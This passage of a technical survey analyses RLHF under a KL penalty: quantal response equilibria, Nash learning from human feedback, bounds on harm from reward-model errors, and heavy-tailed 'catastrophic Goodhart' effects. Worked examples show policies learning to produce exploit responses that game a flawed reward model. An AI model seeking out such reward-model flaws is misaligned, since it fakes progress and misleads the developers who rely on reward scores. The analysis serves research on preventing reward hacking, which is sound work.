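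In the other process, which Lawrence Blume analysed in 1993, each player holds one action and responds to the others' current actions rather than to averages. From time to time, a randomly chosen player revises their action by the logit rule. At any positive β, the rule gives every action a positive probability, so the process can reach every combination of actions and has a single long-run distribution. In a potential game with potential Φ, a revision is exp(ΔΦ/β) times as likely to lead to one action as to another, where ΔΦ is the potential under the first action minus the potential under the second. The long-run distribution balances these moves, so it gives each combination of actions a probability proportional to exp(Φ/β).

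This is the logit formula for the whole group, and the single-chooser bound on log-ratios still applies. But the bound now depends on the span of the error in Φ, which grows with the size of the group. Suppose 100 players each earn the fraction of the others whose action they match, at β = 0.4, and all overrate A by 0.02. The error in Φ has a span of 2, so everyone playing A becomes exp(5), or about 150, times as likely as everyone playing B. Without the error, the two would be equally likely. In a population that adjusts smoothly from the low equilibrium, the share playing A would only rise from 14.5% to about 16%. If players instead revise one at a time, the group will eventually spend most of its time with most players on A, but this may take very long because the expected wait grows exponentially with the number of players.

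*Stability of Mixed-Strategy-Based Iterative Logit Quantal Response Dynamics in Game Theory* (Zhuang, Di and Wu, 2018) compares this kind of revision with repeatedly applying the logit rule to the players' probabilities. It finds that the long-run outcomes of revision generally differ substantially from QREs, so a prediction about a payoff error has to specify how players adjust as well as the temperature.

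### When less noise prevents learning

Compte (2025), in *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (first circulated in 2023), shows that increasing precision can itself keep experienced players from approaching a Nash equilibrium. His players start out choosing at random. At each level of precision, they repeatedly apply the logit rule to one another's latest strategies, and they become slightly more precise only if those strategies settle down. In some games, the strategies no longer settle down once precision reaches some finite level.

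His simplest example has four actions. The first three beat one another in a cycle, as in rock–paper–scissors, and both players choosing the fourth is a Nash equilibrium. Only the first action's payoff against the fourth varies.

| Payoff of the first action against the fourth | Probability of the fourth action where learning ends | Temperatures at which repeated responses are unstable |
|---|---|---|
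| 0.49 | 100% | none |
| 0.5 | 43% | 0.31–0.33 |
| 0.7 | 34% | 0.14–0.38 |
| 0.9 | 30% | 0.03–0.41 |

Raising this payoff from 0.49 to 0.5 creates a narrow range of temperatures at which play is unstable. Players who start from random choice cannot cross this range, so their final behaviour changes completely, even though play would be stable again beyond it. The payoff change is tiny compared with the temperature at which learning stops, so a high temperature relative to the error does not prevent a large change in behaviour here.

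Part of this instability comes from the size of the steps. Compte's players jump all the way to their new response each time, and he acknowledges that gradual adjustment would be more stable. In the zero-sum version of the matching game, players who jump fail to settle at the equilibrium when β is below 1/2, while smooth adjustment still converges to it. Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma (2026), in *Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics*, prove that some Nash equilibria are unstable under every rule in a broad class of gradual rules that apply the softmax to accumulated payoffs. A modified rule can make a logit equilibrium locally stable in any game with smooth payoffs, but that equilibrium is usually not a Nash equilibrium.

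Players may also distrust their beliefs about each other. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) defines a "robust logit QRE" whose parameters include the temperature of choice and a player's confidence in a belief about how altruistic the opponent is. Low confidence shifts the belief towards selfish opponents by an exponential factor, and full confidence gives the ordinary logit QRE. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma example, a player starts with a belief of 64% that the opponent is altruistic enough, and the condition for cooperation requires at least 50%. The belief falls to 57% at a confidence of 20, 36% at 5 and 1% at 1, so cooperation can collapse even if the original belief was right. This robustness guards against a wrong belief about the opponent but does not limit the effect of a wrong payoff.

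### Can behaviour confirm the temperature?

The sensitivity limits assume that β stays the same when payoffs change, which for people has to be tested empirically. QRE with unrestricted noise can match any pattern of behaviour, so Haile and colleagues conclude that a close fit in a single game is uninformative unless the researcher restricted the noise beforehand.

Goeree and colleagues replied with regular QRE, which restricts how choice probabilities respond to payoffs instead of restricting the noise. Its four axioms are that every action has a positive probability, probabilities change smoothly with payoffs, raising an action's payoff makes it more likely, and better actions are more likely than worse ones. They apply these axioms to a matching pennies game in which the row player gets 9 instead of 1 for one of the two matches, and find that only a sixth of all possible pairs of choice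 probabilities satisfy them. The axioms also imply that raising this payoff makes the row player choose the corresponding action more often, whereas the Nash equilibrium predicts no change. Laboratory experiments have agreed with the axioms.

This reply makes QRE testable, but it doesn't determine a temperature. Goeree and colleagues show that logit players can produce any point in the permitted region if the two players may have different temperatures. Haile and colleagues think comparisons across games are more promising if the distribution of the noise doesn't change when the payoffs do, an assumption they call invariance. Suppose a researcher ranks a player's actions by how much their expected payoffs rose between two games, relative to the player's average. Invariance implies that the combined probability of the highest-ranked actions, however many are counted, cannot fall.

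The sensitivity limits also require invariance, and the evidence for it is weak. Haile and colleagues cite one formal test that rejected a fixed noise distribution and several studies in which the best-fitting noise changed as players gained experience. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2019) analyzed a series of matching pennies experiments with a test that doesn't assume logit noise. It rejected QRE for the pooled data but could not reject quantal response for over half of the individual players.

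In RLHF this objection has less force, because the developer writes β into the training objective.

### When training is a game between two policies

A reward model gives every response a single score, so it cannot represent circular preferences, in which people prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites evidence that such cycles occur in human preference data. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* replaces the score with a preference model P(y ≻ y′), the probability that people prefer y to y′. The result is the competition between two KL-penalised policies whose solution Horwitz and colleagues identify as a QRE. At the equilibrium both policies are the same, and

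π(y) is proportional to π0(y)·exp(P(y ≻ π)/β),

where P(y ≻ π) is the probability that y beats a response drawn from π. A response's payoff therefore depends on the policy itself, as in any QRE.

One policy's win rate is one minus the other's, so the game has a constant sum and belongs to the safer class. Nash-MD, the algorithm in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, trains the policy against a mixture of its current and initial versions. It converges to the equilibrium in the simplest setting, where the policy stores a separate probability for every response. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a version of the method won 59.8% of comparisons with an RLHF-trained model on a summarisation task.

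A unique equilibrium doesn't guarantee that practical training converges. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies a simple method in which a policy trains against itself, and proves that it converges. Because the method may still be unstable, the paper embeds its updates in a proximal-point scheme, which adds a pull towards a recent version of the policy. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* changes the game so that one policy moves first and the other responds. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the simultaneous game to diffusion models, which generate images and other data by removing noise in steps.

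All of this concerns the equilibrium of a given preference game. In practice, developers first fit a preference model to data and then look for the equilibrium of the fitted game, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* describes. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that most analyses assume the game is fixed and known.

The zero-sum argument applies directly to a wrong preference model. The reference policy adds the same term to the old and new equations, so it cancels when they are subtracted. If the fitted probability is never off by more than ε, the error span is at most 2ε, and the equilibrium policy shifts at most ε/(2β) of its probability. Circular preferences and competition between the policies don't loosen this limit. But β is now in units of win probability, and typical values may be too small for the limit to help.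 When ε = 0.1 and β is 0.05 or less, the limit allows all of the probability to shift.

One advantage of win rates over scores is that they cannot exceed 1. In the earlier example, a reward model scores a string of gibberish at 10 and every other response at 0, and plain RLHF with β = 0.1 multiplies the gibberish's weight by exp(100). A preference model fitted to the same scores would predict that the gibberish beats any other response almost every time, while other responses beat each other half the time, so its win rate is only about 1/2 higher than theirs. For a fair comparison, β should be four times smaller, 0.025, because near a tie the win probability changes a quarter as fast as the score. The weight then grows by a factor of exp(20), about 500 million. That is harmless if the reference gives the gibberish a probability of 10⁻²⁰, but if the probability is 10⁻⁵, the trained policy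 produces almost nothing else.

The equilibrium also carries a guarantee about the reference policy. Neither policy can gain by deviating, so the trained policy π̂ must do at least as well against the reference as it does against itself. According to the fitted model, it therefore beats the reference with a probability of at least 1/2 + β·KL(π̂‖π0). Its true win rate is at least

1/2 + β·KL(π̂‖π0) − (average error),

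where the average error is how much the model overstates π̂'s chances against responses from the reference. At β = 0.025 and a divergence of 10 nats, the model would have to overstate them by more than 25 percentage points on average before people preferred the reference.

This guarantee covers the reference as an opponent, but a Nash policy should also perform well against other opponents. A strong opponent can target the policy's weaknesses, so the policy's shortfall depends on the model's errors on pairs of responses that may be rare under the reference. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* therefore uses adversarial policies to choose which new comparisons to collect, so that the data cover the opponents most likely to beat the trained policy.

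## How much harm can a wrong reward do at a given KL penalty?

In the preference game, the policy competes against another policy. Ordinary RLHF has no opponent, but maximising reward minus the KL penalty is equivalent to maximising reward against an imaginary adversary who can change the rewards within a budget set by β. This equivalence leads to a limit on harm, defined as the fall in true reward from the reference policy to the trained one.

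### The penalty as an adversary

Suppose the adversary sees the policy π and replaces each reward r(y) with r(y) − Δ(y). A positive Δ(y) lowers the reward of response y, and a negative one raises it. The adversary's budget is

E₀[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1,

where E₀ is the average over responses from the reference policy π0. The lowest expected reward that the adversary can force on π is then exactly the KL-penalised objective:

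min E_π[r − Δ] = E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π0).

The proof rests on the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. For any function h of the response,

E_π[h] ≤ KL(π‖π0) + log E₀[exp(h)].

To see why, let q be the distribution proportional to π0(y)·exp(h(y)). Then KL(π‖q) equals KL(π‖π0) − E_π[h] + log E₀[exp(h)], which is never negative. Setting h = Δ/β and multiplying by β gives E_π[Δ] ≤ β·KL(π‖π0) for every Δ within the budget. The adversary reaches this limit with Δ(y) = β·log(π(y)/π0(y)), which uses exactly the full budget because the probabilities π(y) sum to 1. The worst case therefore lowers the reward of every response that π has made more likely and raises the reward of every response it has made less likely.

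Ortega and Lee (2014) gave this reading of the KL penalty in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*. Their adversary has no fixed budget for reducing rewards, but it incurs a penalty that grows exponentially with the reductions. Against the optimal policy, the adversary makes all responses equally rewarding. The logit formula gives that policy as π(y) = π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z, so the worst-case reduction is r(y) − β·log Z, which leaves every response with a reward of β·log Z. Shifting probability between responses then doesn't raise the expected reward, as in a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium.

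The budget form comes from *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022), which plots the permitted rewards for two actions worth 1.1 and 0.8. With a uniform reference and β = 1, β·log Z is 0.961. The worst case lowers the first reward by 0.139 and raises the second by 0.161, so that both equal 0.961. The optimal policy is therefore guaranteed an expected reward of at least 0.961 under every change within the budget.

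### How the budget shrinks

A reduction in one response's reward must be offset by increases elsewhere, and because of the exponential, large reductions require disproportionately large increases. Suppose the reference gives two responses equal probability and the adversary wants to lower the first response's reward by 0.5.

| Temperature | Increase needed in the other reward | Largest possible reduction |
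|---|---|---|
| β = 5 | 0.56 | 3.5 |
| β = 1 | 1.05 | 0.69 |
| β = 0.5 | no increase is enough | 0.35 |

In general, the adversary cannot lower the reward of a response with reference probability p by more than β·log(1/p). Any change within the budget at one β is also within it at every higher β, so the set of permitted changes shrinks as β falls. At very high β, the adversary can make almost any change that does not lower the average reward under the reference. As β approaches zero, it can no longer lower any reward.

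A stronger penalty guarantees a lower value, but the guarantee holds for a wider range of rewards. The guaranteed value is close to the reference policy's average reward at high β and rises towards the best reward as β falls, because the policy then guards against fewer changes to the reward. In the example with rewards of 1.1 and 0.8, it is 0.951 at β = 10 and 1.036 at β = 0.1.

An earlier paper, *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021), reached a different conclusion about the size of the set. It analysed an entropy bonus instead of a KL penalty. In one demonstration, a robot trained with the bonus pushed a puck to its goal by many routes and often got past an obstacle added later, while a robot trained without the bonus almost always hit the obstacle. But the paper's permitted set of rewards excludes the reward used in training, and the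 paper concludes that the method is not robust with respect to that reward.

Brekelmans and colleagues trace this conclusion to the constant β·log n, by which the entropy objective exceeds the KL objective when there are n actions and the reference is uniform. This constant raises the value that must be guaranteed. The entropy version therefore requires Σ exp(Δ/β) ≤ 1, without the factor 1/n, so the adversary has to raise every reward. With the KL divergence, the adversary's set contains the training reward and grows with β, as one would expect.

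The adversary also appears under other penalties and in tasks with many steps. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proves that any convex penalty corresponds to an adversary who is penalised for changing the reward, and that the penalised policy is optimal for the resulting worst-case reward. This optimality means little for a single response with a KL penalty, because the worst-case reward is then the same for every response and every policy is optimal for it.

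### From the adversary to a bound on harm

No real adversary is choosing the errors of a reward model, and nothing keeps those errors within the budget. In fact, a reward model that overrates some responses and underrates none always exceeds it, since E₀[exp(e/β)] is then above 1. Adding a constant to all rewards solves this problem. Let

c = β·log E₀[exp(e/β)].

The shifted error e − c meets the budget exactly. Apply the guarantee to the trained policy π̂ with r = r̂ and Δ = e − c. Since r̂ − e is the true reward,

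E_π̂[r∗] ≥ E_π̂[r̂] − β·KL(π̂‖π0) − c.

The first two terms on the right are the objective that π̂ maximises. The reference policy has zero KL divergence from itself, so it scores E₀[r̂] on this objective, and π̂ scores at least as much. Therefore E_π̂[r∗] ≥ E₀[r̂] − c. Subtracting both sides from E₀[r∗] gives

harm ≤ β·log E₀[exp((e − E₀[e])/β)].

The bound holds for any policy that scores at least as well as the reference on the penalised proxy objective, so π̂ need not be the exact optimum. With many prompts, the bound holds for each one, so the average harm is at most the average of the bounds.

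The right-hand side depends only on β and the distribution of the error under the reference policy. At high β the bound is close to Var₀(e)/(2β), where Var₀(e) is the variance of the error under that policy. As β approaches zero, the bound rises to the largest error minus the average error. At intermediate β, the exponential gives large errors far more weight than their frequency alone would, and if the errors are heavy-tailed, the average of the exponential can be infinite.

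Two assumptions about the error give simple formulas:

- If the error has span s, Hoeffding's lemma gives harm ≤ s²/(8β).
- If the error is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, harm ≤ σ²/(2β). Sub-Gaussian means that E₀[exp(λ(e − E₀[e]))] is at most exp(λ²σ²/2) for every λ, so the tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution.

The loss in the regularised true objective J is also limited to s²/(8β), and harm can never exceed that loss. The policy that maximises J has a J of at least E₀[r∗], which is the reference policy's J. The trained policy's expected true reward is at least its own J, because J is that reward minus the KL penalty, which is never negative.

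This link also turns other bounds on J into bounds on harm. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) bounds the loss in J by the mean squared error under the current policy, divided by β. The underlying inequality holds as long as the proxy underrates no response by more than β. The bound contains no exponential, so a few very large errors matter less if the policy rarely produces the responses where they occur. But the error is averaged over the trained policy's responses, which nobody can sample before training.

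The general bound is often much tighter than the span formula because it accounts for how rare the errors are. For the string of gibberish that the reference produces with probability 10⁻²⁰ and the reward model overrates by 10, the span formula gives 12.5 at β = 1 and 125 at β = 0.1, while the general bound gives about 2·10⁻¹⁶ and 5.4. The actual harm can come close to 5.4. If the gibberish has a true reward of −5 and a proxy reward of 5, and everything else is worth 0, the policy trained at β = 0.1 produces gibberish 98% of the time and the harm is 4.9.

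### An example with three kinds of response

Suppose a reference model mostly gives ordinary answers, sometimes gives excellent ones, and very rarely gives answers that exploit a flaw in the reward model.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Proxy reward | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.989 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Excellent | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Exploit | 0.001 | −1 | 5 | 6 |

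The reward model is right about 99.9% of the reference's answers, and the reference earns an average true reward of 0.009. At β = 1, training multiplies the weight of the excellent answers by exp(1), to 0.027, and that of the exploits by exp(5), to 0.148. The other answers keep their weight of 0.989, so the total is 1.165. The average true reward falls to (0.027 − 0.148)/1.165, or −0.10. The bound on harm is log(0.999 + 0.001·exp(6)) − 0.006, or 0.33, where 0.006 is the average error under the reference.

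| Temperature | Share of exploits | True reward | Harm | Bound on harm | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 5 | 0.27% | 0.0095 | −0.0005 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| β = 2 | 1.2% | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| β = 1 | 13% | −0.10 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| β = 0.5 | 95% | −0.95 | 0.96 | 2.5 | 0.99 |

At β = 5 the harm is negative because training has slightly improved the model. At β = 0.5 the bound of 2.5 is useless, because no response is worth less than −1 and so harm cannot exceed 1.009. With s = 6, the span formula gives 0.9 at β = 5 but is already useless at β = 2, where it gives 2.25.

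The last column comes from putting back something the proof gave away. The trained policy does not merely match the reference on the penalised proxy objective but beats it, by

β·log E₀[exp((r̂ − E₀[r̂])/β)].

This is the same expression as the bound on harm, with the proxy reward in place of the error. Subtracting it from that bound gives the tighter bound, which is within 3% of the actual harm at β = 0.5. If the proxy reward varies more than its error, as measured by this expression, the tighter bound is negative, which proves that training has increased the true reward.

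In the example, a temperature high enough to keep the harm small also suppresses most of the benefit of training. Even with a perfect reward model, training at β = 5 would raise the true reward only from 0.009 to 0.011. Reaching 0.6 would require a β of about 0.2, and at that temperature a policy trained on the flawed proxy produces almost nothing but exploits.

### Normally distributed errors

How close harm can come to the bound depends on how the error relates to the true reward. Suppose the two are jointly normal under the reference policy, with variance v for the true reward, σ² for the error, and covariance k between them. Multiplying a joint normal density by exp(r̂/β) leaves the variances unchanged and shifts each mean by that variable's covariance with r̂, divided by β. The true reward therefore changes by

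(v + k)/β.

Training does harm only if k is below −v, meaning that the reward model errs upwards on bad responses strongly enough to outweigh the true reward's own contribution to the proxy. Since k cannot be lower than −σ√v, the harm is at most (σ√v − v)/β. This is largest when √v = σ/2, where it equals

σ²/(4β).

The worst case is a proxy that is the exact negative of the true reward, with an error of −2r∗. Even then, the harm is only half the general bound of σ²/(2β). The proof of that bound treats the policy's proxy gain as zero and assumes that the policy moves in the direction that raises the error fastest. No normally distributed proxy satisfies both assumptions.

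If the error is independent of the true reward, k is zero and the true gain is v/β, however large σ is. Even without the normal distribution, independent error doesn't change the true gain, provided E₀[exp(e/β)] is finite. The optimal policy weights each response by exp(r∗/β)·exp(e/β). Under independence, the second factor has the same average at every level of true reward, so it cancels, and the true reward has the same distribution as it would with a perfect reward model.

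The noise still increases the KL divergence, because the policy is optimized for the noise as well as the true reward. In the normal case, the divergence is (v + σ²)/(2β²). With v = 1, σ² = 3 and β = 1, the true gain is 1, the same as without noise, but the divergence is 2 nats instead of 0.5. A developer who limits the divergence to 2 nats, instead of fixing β, would get a true gain of 2 from a perfect reward model and 1 from the noisy one. Independent noise therefore reduces the true gain if the developer fixes the divergence rather than β.

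*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* derives a matching result from responses selected for a high proxy score rather than from a trained policy. The true reward accounts for a share v/(v + σ²) of the increase in the proxy, which is a quarter in the example with σ² = 3. If independent normal noise were the only problem, the true reward would always rise with the proxy. In the paper's experiments, it eventually fell, so the errors must have had another distribution or depended on the true reward.

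*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if errors are independent and light-tailed, the optimal policy under a KL penalty improves the true reward, and the improvement can be made arbitrarily large. If errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can get an arbitrarily high proxy reward while its true reward barely differs from the reference policy's.

### Limits in terms of KL divergence

Developers can measure how far a trained model has moved from its reference, so it is useful to have limits in terms of KL divergence as well as β. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proves that if a reward is sub-Gaussian under the reference with parameter σ, then every policy π satisfies

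|E_π[r] − E₀[r]| ≤ σ·√(2·KL(π‖π0)).

The proof applies the Donsker–Varadhan inequality to h = λ(r − E₀[r]). This shows that the gain in reward is at most KL/λ + λσ²/2 for every positive λ. The bound is smallest at λ = √(2·KL)/σ, which gives the formula. The same argument with −r in place of r bounds the loss.

The limit holds for any training method. When the reward is normally distributed, the logit policy reaches it exactly. Mroueh avoids the simpler assumption of a bounded reward because typical reward models end in a linear layer, whose output is unbounded. For somewhat heavier, "sub-gamma" tails, the limit gains a term proportional to the KL divergence itself.

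The same formula applies to best-of-n sampling, in which the model draws n responses and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Mroueh shows that, under fairly general conditions, the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the reference is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 1,000 this bound is 5.9 nats, so the expected reward can rise by at most 3.4σ.

Applied to the error instead of the reward, the square-root formula limits overstatement, the amount by which the proxy gain exceeds the true gain. If σ now refers to the error and K is the divergence of the trained policy, overstatement is at most σ√(2K). Harm is overstatement minus the proxy gain, which is at least βK, and therefore

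harm ≤ σ√(2K) − βK.

The right-hand side is largest at K = σ²/(2β²), where it equals σ²/(2β), the earlier bound. Beyond that point, a larger divergence makes harm less likely at a fixed β. If K exceeds 2σ²/β², the right-hand side is negative and the true reward must have risen, because a policy diverges that far only if the proxy gain is larger than the errors can explain. With σ = 1 and β = 0.5, this threshold is 8 nats. A developer who reaches 8 nats by lowering β has no such assurance, because the threshold rises as β falls.

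Mroueh also derives a limit on the true gain from training on a proxy. If π∗ is the optimal policy for the true reward at the same β, then

true gain ≤ proxy gain − β·log E_π∗[exp((e − E₀[e])/β)].

The last term is large when the reward model overrates the responses that a well-trained policy would give. Mroueh offers this to explain why the true reward drops in experiments, but the inequality only limits how much the true reward can rise, so it doesn't by itself imply a drop. In the three-response example at β = 1, the true reward falls by 0.11, but the inequality allows a gain of up to 0.52 because exploits are so rare under π∗ that their error contributes little to the last term.

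### When the true reward turns down

A bound on harm says nothing about whether lowering β a little further would help. For that, let t = 1/β and differentiate the logit policy with respect to t. The logarithm of π(y) is log π0(y) + t·r̂(y) − log Z, and the derivative of log Z is the average proxy reward under the current policy. So π(y) changes at the rate π(y)·(r̂(y) − E_π[r̂]), and the true reward changes at the rate

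dE_π[r∗]/dt = Cov_π(r∗, r̂).

The slope of the true reward is its covariance with the proxy reward over the current policy's responses. The slope of the proxy reward is its own variance over the same responses, so it is never negative. Lowering β therefore never reduces the proxy reward, and overoptimisation begins where the covariance turns from positive to negative.

Since the proxy is the true reward plus the error, the covariance equals Var_π(r∗) + Cov_π(r∗, e). It is negative when high errors go with low true rewards strongly enough for the second term to outweigh the first. In the jointly normal case neither term changes with β, so the true reward either always rises or always falls as β decreases.

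In the three-response example, the correlation between true and proxy reward under the reference is 0.25. As β falls, the exploits make up a growing share of the responses, which lowers the covariance between the two rewards. The covariance reaches zero at β ≈ 5.9, where the true reward peaks at 0.0095. As β falls further, the true reward declines but stays above the reference's 0.009 until β ≈ 3.4. Between these two values of β, the policy is overoptimised but training has not yet done harm.

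A positive correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy thus guarantees only that the optimised policy improves on the reference at some sufficiently high β. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, in which a proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under the reference policy but the policy optimised for it earns less true reward than the reference.

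The temperature β affects how fast the true reward changes, but it cannot make a harmful change beneficial. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) makes this point by applying the same derivative to the probability that the policy ends up in a set of hard cases. Raising β slows the movement of probability into that set, but preventing it entirely requires information about which cases are hard.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) use the covariance condition to find the turning point for "soft" best-of-n, which draws n responses and picks one by the logit rule. They also state that any true reward has at most one turning point under a broad class of methods that includes logit policies.

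That claim is too strong. We can add a fourth kind of response to the example, with a reference probability of one in a billion, a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 10. The true reward still peaks near β = 5.9 and falls to −0.91 at β = 0.5, but it then climbs to 0.996 at β = 0.25 as the new response displaces the exploits. A logit policy's true reward has at most one turning point as β changes if the average true reward of responses with the same proxy score first rises with that score and then falls. The original three responses fit this pattern, and so does a synthetic test by Khalaf and colleagues, in which the proxy equals the true reward except among the top-scoring responses, where higher scores mean lower true rewards.

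When the true reward has a single peak, a developer can search for it. Khalaf and colleagues do so using responses with both proxy and true scores, and suggest getting the true scores from a stronger but more expensive reward model. If optimizing the proxy lowers the true reward from the start, their method stays at the reference policy. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* similarly uses a small calibration sample, but also lets the weight on the proxy become negative. A negative weight is right when the proxy and the true reward have negative covariance under the reference policy, because the policy can then gain true reward by moving away from what the reward model prefers.

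Either method works only if the sample contains the errors that matter. In the three-response example, a sample of 100 answers from the reference would contain no exploit nine times out of ten. The covariance would then look positive at every temperature, and the calibrated penalty would be zero.

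## What happens when reward errors have heavy tails?

The bound on harm contains the average of exp(e/β) under the reference policy, where e is the reward error. This average is finite if e has a maximum. If e has no maximum, large errors must become rare faster than exp(e/β) grows. Otherwise the average is infinite, and the formula sets no limit on harm.

### The threshold temperature

Suppose the errors follow an exponential distribution with mean m, so that an error exceeds x with probability exp(−x/m). The average of exp(e/β) is then finite only if β is above m, and the bound becomes

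harm ≤ −β·log(1 − m/β) − m.

With m = 1, the bound is 0.05 at β = 10, 0.39 at β = 2 and 3.7 at β = 1.01. It is infinite when β ≤ 1. Mroueh's sub-gamma tails have the same kind of threshold, because their definition bounds the exponential average only when β exceeds a scale parameter.

Below the threshold, the training objective also fails, because no policy maximizes it. Suppose the proxy reward has this exponential tail, again with a mean of 1. Raising its average to 100 requires a KL divergence of at least 94 nats. At β = 1.1, the minimum penalty is 104, which exceeds the gain of 99, but at β = 0.9 it is only 85. At β = 0.9, the net gain keeps growing as the average rises, so there is no optimal policy.

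For normally distributed errors, the average is finite at every temperature, because their tails shrink faster than any exponential. For heavy-tailed errors, such as those with a power-law or lognormal distribution, it is infinite at every temperature. For errors with exponential tails, it is finite only above a threshold temperature, which depends on the units of the reward. At β = 0.1, the average is finite only if the probability of a large error falls by more than a factor of e (about 2.7) for every additional 0.1 of error.

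### A high average score at almost no KL cost

*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, another distribution can have an arbitrarily high average score while keeping an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. The proof uses a distribution that raises the probability of a score above a high cut-off t to c/t, for some constant c. Since these scores all exceed t, they contribute at least c to the average, however rare they are.

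For example, suppose a score exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for x ≥ 1. The average score is 1.5, and scores above t average 1.5t. With c = 10, the construction gives the following.

| Cut-off t | Chance of a score above t, reference | Chance of a score above t, new policy | New average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 10% | 16.3 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 16.5 | 0.15 |
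| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.1% | 16.5 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 16.5 | 0.0003 |

Raising the probability that the reward error exceeds t from q to p uses about p·log(p/q) nats of KL divergence and adds at least about p·t to the average error. The gain per nat is therefore at least about t/log(p/q). Under a power law with q = t⁻³, log(1/q) is 3·log t, so the gain per nat grows without limit as t rises. Under an exponential tail with mean 1, log(1/q) equals t, so adding 10 points this way takes about 10 nats at any high cut-off. Under a normal tail, the number of nats needed for the same gain rises with t. A chi-squared penalty would prevent this exploitation in the power-law example, because it grows with the ratio p/q rather than its logarithm.

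Increasing β does not help. At β = 100, the policy in the third row gains 15 and incurs a penalty of 2. The average score can also grow while the divergence shrinks, if the probability of a score above t falls more slowly than 1/t. If it falls as 1/t^0.8, a cut-off of ten billion gives an average score of about 150 with a divergence of half a millionth of a nat.

*What's in a ball?* (Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer, 2015) had already described this effect in risk modelling. Analysts sometimes compute the worst average loss over all models within a given KL divergence of their own. If their model has heavier tails than an exponential, any limit above zero allows models with an infinite average loss.

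### From scores to language models

*Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that the result for score distributions also holds for a policy that chooses responses one token at a time. Adding a token has only one possible result, and the reward depends only on the finished text, so for any distribution over complete responses, there is a token-by-token policy that produces it. The proof multiplies the probability of every response that scores above the cut-off by one factor, and the probability of every other response by another. Responses with equal scores keep their relative probabilities, so the divergence between the two policies equals the divergence between the two score distributions. The proof doesn't cover environments that are themselves random, where an agent has less control over the outcome.

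The paper adds that if the true reward is light-tailed, its average has to approach the reference level as the KL divergence goes to zero. In the last row of the table, a sub-Gaussian true reward can move by at most 0.024σ under Mroueh's square-root limit. The proxy reward can therefore grow arbitrarily large while the true reward stays near the reference level. The paper calls this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

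"Catastrophic" is a strong word for the result above, since the policy behaves almost exactly like the reference. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. The result above is an example of the weak law because it assumes a light-tailed true reward. Without that assumption, the harm can be unlimited. If every response above the cut-off has a true reward of minus its score, the policy in the third row lowers the average true reward by about 15 with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, and a larger c lowers it further. A better proof therefore could not replace the infinite bound with a finite one.

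A strong effect can also occur with a light-tailed true reward if optimisation moves the policy far from the reference. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) models optimisation as keeping only the outcomes whose proxy exceeds some level. In the paper's example, the true goal is exponentially distributed with mean 1, the error follows a power law, and large errors tend to come with small values of the goal. If the error's tail falls as 1/x³, the expected goal among outcomes with a proxy above 100 is about one millionth, close to its minimum of zero.

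### What independence contributes

*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if errors are light-tailed and independent, the true reward grows without limit as β goes to zero. This requires a true reward with no upper bound. "Light-tailed" must also mean lighter than every exponential, since otherwise the optimal policy stops existing once β falls to a certain threshold.

This result depends mainly on independence, because an independent error cancels out of the optimal policy's true reward. Light tails only ensure that the average of exp(e/β) is finite, which the cancellation requires.

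Even if errors average zero at every level of true reward, true reward may not keep growing as the proxy score rises. The paper gives a counterexample in which true reward is standard normal. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from this middle range. The paper gives the limit of average true reward at these scores as 0, but it is actually 1, because within this range a true reward near 1 needs the smallest error to reach a high score. The counterexample still holds, since true reward stops growing with either limit.

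Some dependence between the error and the true reward is harmless, as in the jointly normal case. Majka and El-Mhamdi find the same when optimisation keeps only outcomes with a high proxy reward, provided the true reward varies more than the error. But the true reward did fall in the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. *Catastrophic Goodhart* considers dependence the most likely reason, because the open reward models it measured looked light-tailed, though it also mentions that the models in those experiments may have had heavier tails.

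### Would training find such a policy?

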